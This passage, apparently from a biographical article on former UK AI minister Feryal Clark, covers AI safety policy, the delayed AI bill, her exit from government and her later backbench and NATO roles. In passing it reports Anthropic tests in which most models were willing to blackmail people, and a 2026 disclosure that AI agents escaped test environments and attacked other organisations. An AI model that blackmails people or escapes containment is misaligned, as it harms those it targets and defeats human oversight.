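According to Kyle, the new name described what the institute had always done. It studied how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. Along with the new name, a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

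The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, responded critically in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It thought the defence partnership marked a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and national security, and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses and could themselves threaten national security.

In his statement to Parliament, Kyle discussed the danger from criminals and hostile states, but also the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He said the country could not afford to ignore such risks, although nobody yet knew their full extent. In Munich he had said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic", but he left that sentence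 out of the statement to Parliament.

Clark's interview with UKTN followed within weeks and had a plainly different tone. She treated AGI as a hypothetical subject that had taken up too much attention, while Kyle treated loss of control over it as something to avoid "at all costs". They did not strictly contradict each other. Clark was criticising how the Conservatives had talked to the public, and a minister can think that a danger is real and also that her predecessors talked about little else. It is unwise to put much weight on her remark about AGI, because it is known only from a reporter's paraphrase.

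That paraphrase is the closest thing to a comment by Clark on the more extreme risks. She appears to have made no public statement on loss of control (people becoming unable to stop or correct an AI system), superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). This doesn't show what she believed, since a minister's written answers depend on what MPs ask, and other statements may have gone unrecorded. Her successor, Kanishka Narayan, addressed two of these subjects in December 2025. He wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, and two weeks later Parallel Parliament recorded his answer to an MP's question about AI systems that might evade human control.

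### The argument over the bill's timing

Clark argued for talking about AI's benefits because people who hear only frightening things about it may refuse tools that would help them. She told Entrepreneur UK that hospitals in Devon were using AI to identify stroke patients who could receive treatment to break down blood clots. Kyle also made an economic case in his July 2024 statement, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise UK productivity by up to 1.5% a year. At the Lords hearing, the investment minister Poppy Gustafsson, a co-founder of the cyber security company Darktrace, said that Britain's pragmatic approach to AI regulation was an asset because it let companies experiment.

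None of this was necessarily a reason to delay the bill. In her answer of 17 October 2024, Clark had argued that requirements on the most powerful models were "key to increasing public confidence in AI safety", and that greater confidence would lead more people to use AI. If she was right, the bill would have helped deliver the benefits she wanted to talk about.

Polling gave this some support. Nearly four in five people in Britain wanted an AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted the institute to have statutory powers, according to YouGov figures in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Nine in ten thought companies should need approval before training a frontier model, and only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. But polls often find large majorities for safeguards, and these figures do not show how much cost or delay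 people would have accepted for them.

The government waited partly because of the United States. In October 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, Clark told an MP that the government was discussing its approach to AI legislation with the Americans. After Donald Trump returned to office, the US turned against AI regulation. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive" rules could hold back innovation, and Britain, like the US, declined to sign the summit's declaration. By March, lawyers expected the government to delay the bill to stay in line with the US, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). The US position was hard to ignore because most of the companies that the bill would cover were American.

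The government's public explanation was that it wanted to get the law right. Its spokesperson told the Lords on 21 July 2025 that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. This is a serious argument, because AI changes quickly and a badly drafted law could soon be out of date or apply to the wrong companies.

Those who wanted the bill sooner thought that companies' voluntary promises were already failing. In the same exchange, a peer said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the document it had agreed to publish on how the model was tested. They asked whether such cases strengthened the argument for putting safety testing into law. The example was awkward for the government because Clark had said two weeks earlier that it expected companies to keep their agreements.

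Others pointed to the scale of the danger. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told City AM that companies were rushing to build superintelligence and that "every delay puts us all at risk". Olney wanted the institute to have a statutory footing and regulatory powers. She cited tests by the AI company Anthropic in which most models, including its own, were willing to blackmail people. She also quoted Kyle's warning about loss of control to his department, and suggested that ministers should act on it if they believed it.

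Reasonable people could disagree about whether a flawed law would do more harm than another year without one, and so about how quickly to pass the law. The delay to the consultation is harder to defend. A consultation would have committed the government to nothing, and it was the obvious way to find the flaws in a draft. Kyle had promised one "shortly" in July 2024, but the government had not opened it when Clark left office more than 13 months later.

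## Leaving government in September 2025 and the work since

Clark left office in a reshuffle that followed the resignation of the deputy prime minister, Angela Rayner, on 5 September 2025. Half of the cabinet changed jobs or left, according to the Institute for Government (2025), a think tank, although Downing Street sources had told journalists at the start of the month to expect a small reshuffle of junior ministers.

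DSIT kept only one of its five ministers. The table follows the government's notice, *Ministerial appointments* (2025).

| Minister at DSIT | After the reshuffle |
|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Business and trade secretary |
| Patrick Vallance | Stayed, with a second post at the energy department |
| Chris Bryant | Minister of state for business and trade |
| Feryal Clark | Left the government |
| Margaret Jones | Left the government |

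Liz Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary, replaced Kyle. She had limited experience of the technology industry, and the new team faced "a steep learning curve", according to Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall appointed tech secretary*. By 11 September DSIT had five ministers again, but the research lobby group CaSE also worried about their time, because three of them worked for another department as well (*What does the big September reshuffle mean for R&D?*, 2025).

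### Clark's departure

Clark was still doing routine ministerial work on 2 September, when she asked a committee of MPs to approve regulations under the Online Safety Act, according to Westminster Brief. On 7 September, she announced on social media that she would "step back" from her role. In her message to constituents that week, she wrote that she had "stepped down".

The official notice lists Clark among seven junior ministers who "have left the Government". Officials used the same phrase for Rayner, who had resigned, so the wording does not show whether Clark resigned or the prime minister dismissed her.

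Clark told constituents that leaving would let her work even harder for Enfield North, but she did not say that this was why she left. On 9 September the local paper, the Enfield Dispatch, reported that the reason was still unclear (*Local Labour MP leaves ministerial role*). Neither Clark nor the government appears to have given one since.

Besides her highlight, the Local Government Digital and AI Unit, Clark listed the AI Playbook, guidance for civil servants on using AI, and the Spärck AI Scholarships for students. A journalist at Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was less generous, writing in *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* that Clark had "made little impression in the AI policy sphere". That opinion concerns her visibility more than her work inside the department. Kyle and Bryant had usually presented the biggest announcements in her brief.

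### The successor and the new brief

For a few days the UK had no minister for AI. Kanishka Narayan, the MP for Vale of Glamorgan since 2024, had joined DSIT as an under-secretary, but the government had not yet confirmed his role. He had worked with climate and financial technology start-ups before he entered Parliament, according to CaSE.

Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI and online safety, according to Crowther's PoliticsHome profile, *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*. The law firm Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) lists the AI Security Institute and semiconductors among his responsibilities.

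The government split Clark's old post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, and she is the only holder named on its page for the role. It combined AI with online safety, which had been Jones's subject, and gave digital government to Ian Murray, who ranked one step higher but divided his time between DSIT and the culture department.

### On the back benches

Clark has since spoken in Parliament mostly about her constituency and communities with ties to it. None of the debates and question sessions that Westminster Brief lists for her between January and May 2026 were about AI.

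On 8 January 2026, Clark spoke against the "aim to permit" rule in gambling law, which makes it hard for councils to refuse new betting shops and slot machine venues. The next day she told her constituents that Enfield North had 30 gambling premises, and called it "indefensible" that the law still directed councils to approve more. She wanted councils to decide based on evidence of local need and harm, but did not want to ban gambling or close existing premises.

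The government accepted this view in August 2026, when Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, promised to scrap the rule, according to Brent Council's *Prime Minister commits to gambling shop reforms following campaign by Brent* (2026). Clark said she was "delighted", according to Enfield Dispatch's *Government move to restrict spread of adult gaming centres welcomed by Enfield*. She had supported the change but not led the campaign for it. Brent Council credits its own campaign, and the Brent MP Dawn Butler had secured the January debate.

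Later that month, Clark raised the position of Syria's Kurds with David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, at Prime Minister's Questions. She said the city of Kobane was under siege again and that the Kurds who had helped defeat the Islamic State group felt "abandoned by their western allies", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Feryal Clark and David Lammy*. She also raised the matter at a meeting with the foreign secretary and the Middle East minister, which the leader of Haringey Council attended, Kurdistan24's *UK Labour MPs Raise Kurdish Concerns as Western Kurdistan Crisis Deepens* reports.

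In March, Clark criticised her own government's immigration reforms. She said they were so sweeping that they would affect asylum seekers as well as people who had come to Britain under the Ankara agreement, which had let Turkish citizens move there to run businesses.

In May she complained that Enfield North's banking hub, a shared branch for customers of several banks, still had no accessible permanent site. The constituency had won the hub two years earlier, and it had started in temporary space in the council library.

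On 14 September 2026 Clark joined a debate on a petition for a referendum on nationalising the water industry, which 208,000 people had signed. A burst main in Enfield had disrupted water supplies to 4,500 properties for five days in August, and Chase Farm Hospital had cancelled routine operations. Clark said that when a water failure could disrupt NHS treatment, it was a matter of "critical national infrastructure" and not just poor customer service. She was angrier that, after the burst, Thames Water had put bottled water stations where elderly and disabled people without cars struggled to reach them, and had told her that this was "not uncommon", according to Enfield Dispatch's *‘Who is our water industry being run for?’ asks Enfield MP* (2026).

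### The NATO Parliamentary Assembly

In November 2025, Clark took on her main new role, joining the UK's delegation to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. She replaced Nesil Caliskan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 11th November 2025* (2025). Caliskan had become a government whip in the reshuffle in which Clark left office.

The assembly is separate from NATO. Since 1955 it has brought together members of national parliaments to discuss defence and security and hold the alliance to account. It now has 281 members from 32 countries. It does not command forces or decide NATO policy, so its influence depends on persuading governments.

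On 23 November 2026, at the annual session in Berlin, the assembly elected Clark as one of its five vice-presidents. The others come from Spain, Slovakia, Poland and Italy, and the new president is Brendan Boyle, a US congressman. In her statement, Clark named cyber threats and the protection of infrastructure and democratic freedoms among the problems that "no nation can address alone". She met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, during the session, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Local MP takes up senior role on international stage* (2026).

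### What Clark has said about AI since

Clark has said little in public about AI since leaving office. In January 2026 she received an honorary doctorate from Kingston University, partly for her contribution to digital and AI innovation. On that occasion, she talked about the skills people will need as AI changes the workplace, according to Kingston University's *Labour MP and former Minister for AI and Digital Government Feryal Clark*.

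The same month, she told constituents that as a minister she had "played a pivotal role in shaping" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill gives regulators new powers to protect the suppliers and digital services that the NHS, energy and water companies depend on. Clark was responsible for cyber security for 14 months, so she very likely worked on the bill, but she did not say which parts she shaped.

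Her fullest comments came after a visit to London Tech Week in June. In *Weekly Update 13.6.26*, Clark (2026) wrote that Labour was taking a "pro-worker approach to AI" and listed government plans to train 10 million people by 2030 and help young people into technology jobs. Most of the newsletter reads like a summary of government policy, but she also promised that "no one is left behind", which she had not done in her interviews as a minister.

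Later in the same newsletter, in her account of a NATO assembly session in Lithuania, Clark said she was "particularly interested" in how AI could spread disinformation to destabilise democracies. This is a risk from people misusing AI. She still appears not to have spoken publicly about losing control of advanced systems, or to have called for the AI bill since leaving office.

That June, the government released messages to and from Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had dismissed as ambassador to the United States in 2025 over his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. On 20 December 2024 Clark had congratulated Mandelson on his appointment, writing "We are going to need you big time", and told him that she was now Kyle's minister for AI. Mandelson replied with British and American flags followed by "= AI", and later described Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as his "chief AI buddy"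 in the US.

After the release, Clark said she had "no personal relationship" with Mandelson and had thought it important to work professionally with an ambassador who had access to one of the largest AI markets. People knew in December 2024 that Mandelson had been friends with Epstein, but not how close they were, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Local MP’s messages with Peter Mandelson revealed*. The exchange is too short to show much about policy, though it fits the government's view at the time that AI would matter to relations with Washington.

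### The AI post and the promised bill

After Clark left, the government's promise of a law gradually became conditional. In July 2025 she had written that it "will bring forward AI legislation". On 26 January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained that neither the consultation nor a draft bill had appeared, and asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously. The minister replied that the government did not "speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions", according to Westminster Brief. On 16 July another peer asked when AI regulation would come and was told that the government would "legislate where we need to", Westminster Brief also reported.

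Burnham took office days later and abolished DSIT. According to Penketh of BCS, the professional body for IT, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital identity went to the culture department, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government took charge of AI strategy. Narayan became minister of state for AI, with the right to attend cabinet, which Clark had never had. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists several people who had left the government in the same reshuffle as Clark, including Rayner and Justin Madders, but not Clark. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Narayan then said he would consider making companies test models before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. An MP had asked Clark about the same measure a year earlier, and she had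 not answered yes or no.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).
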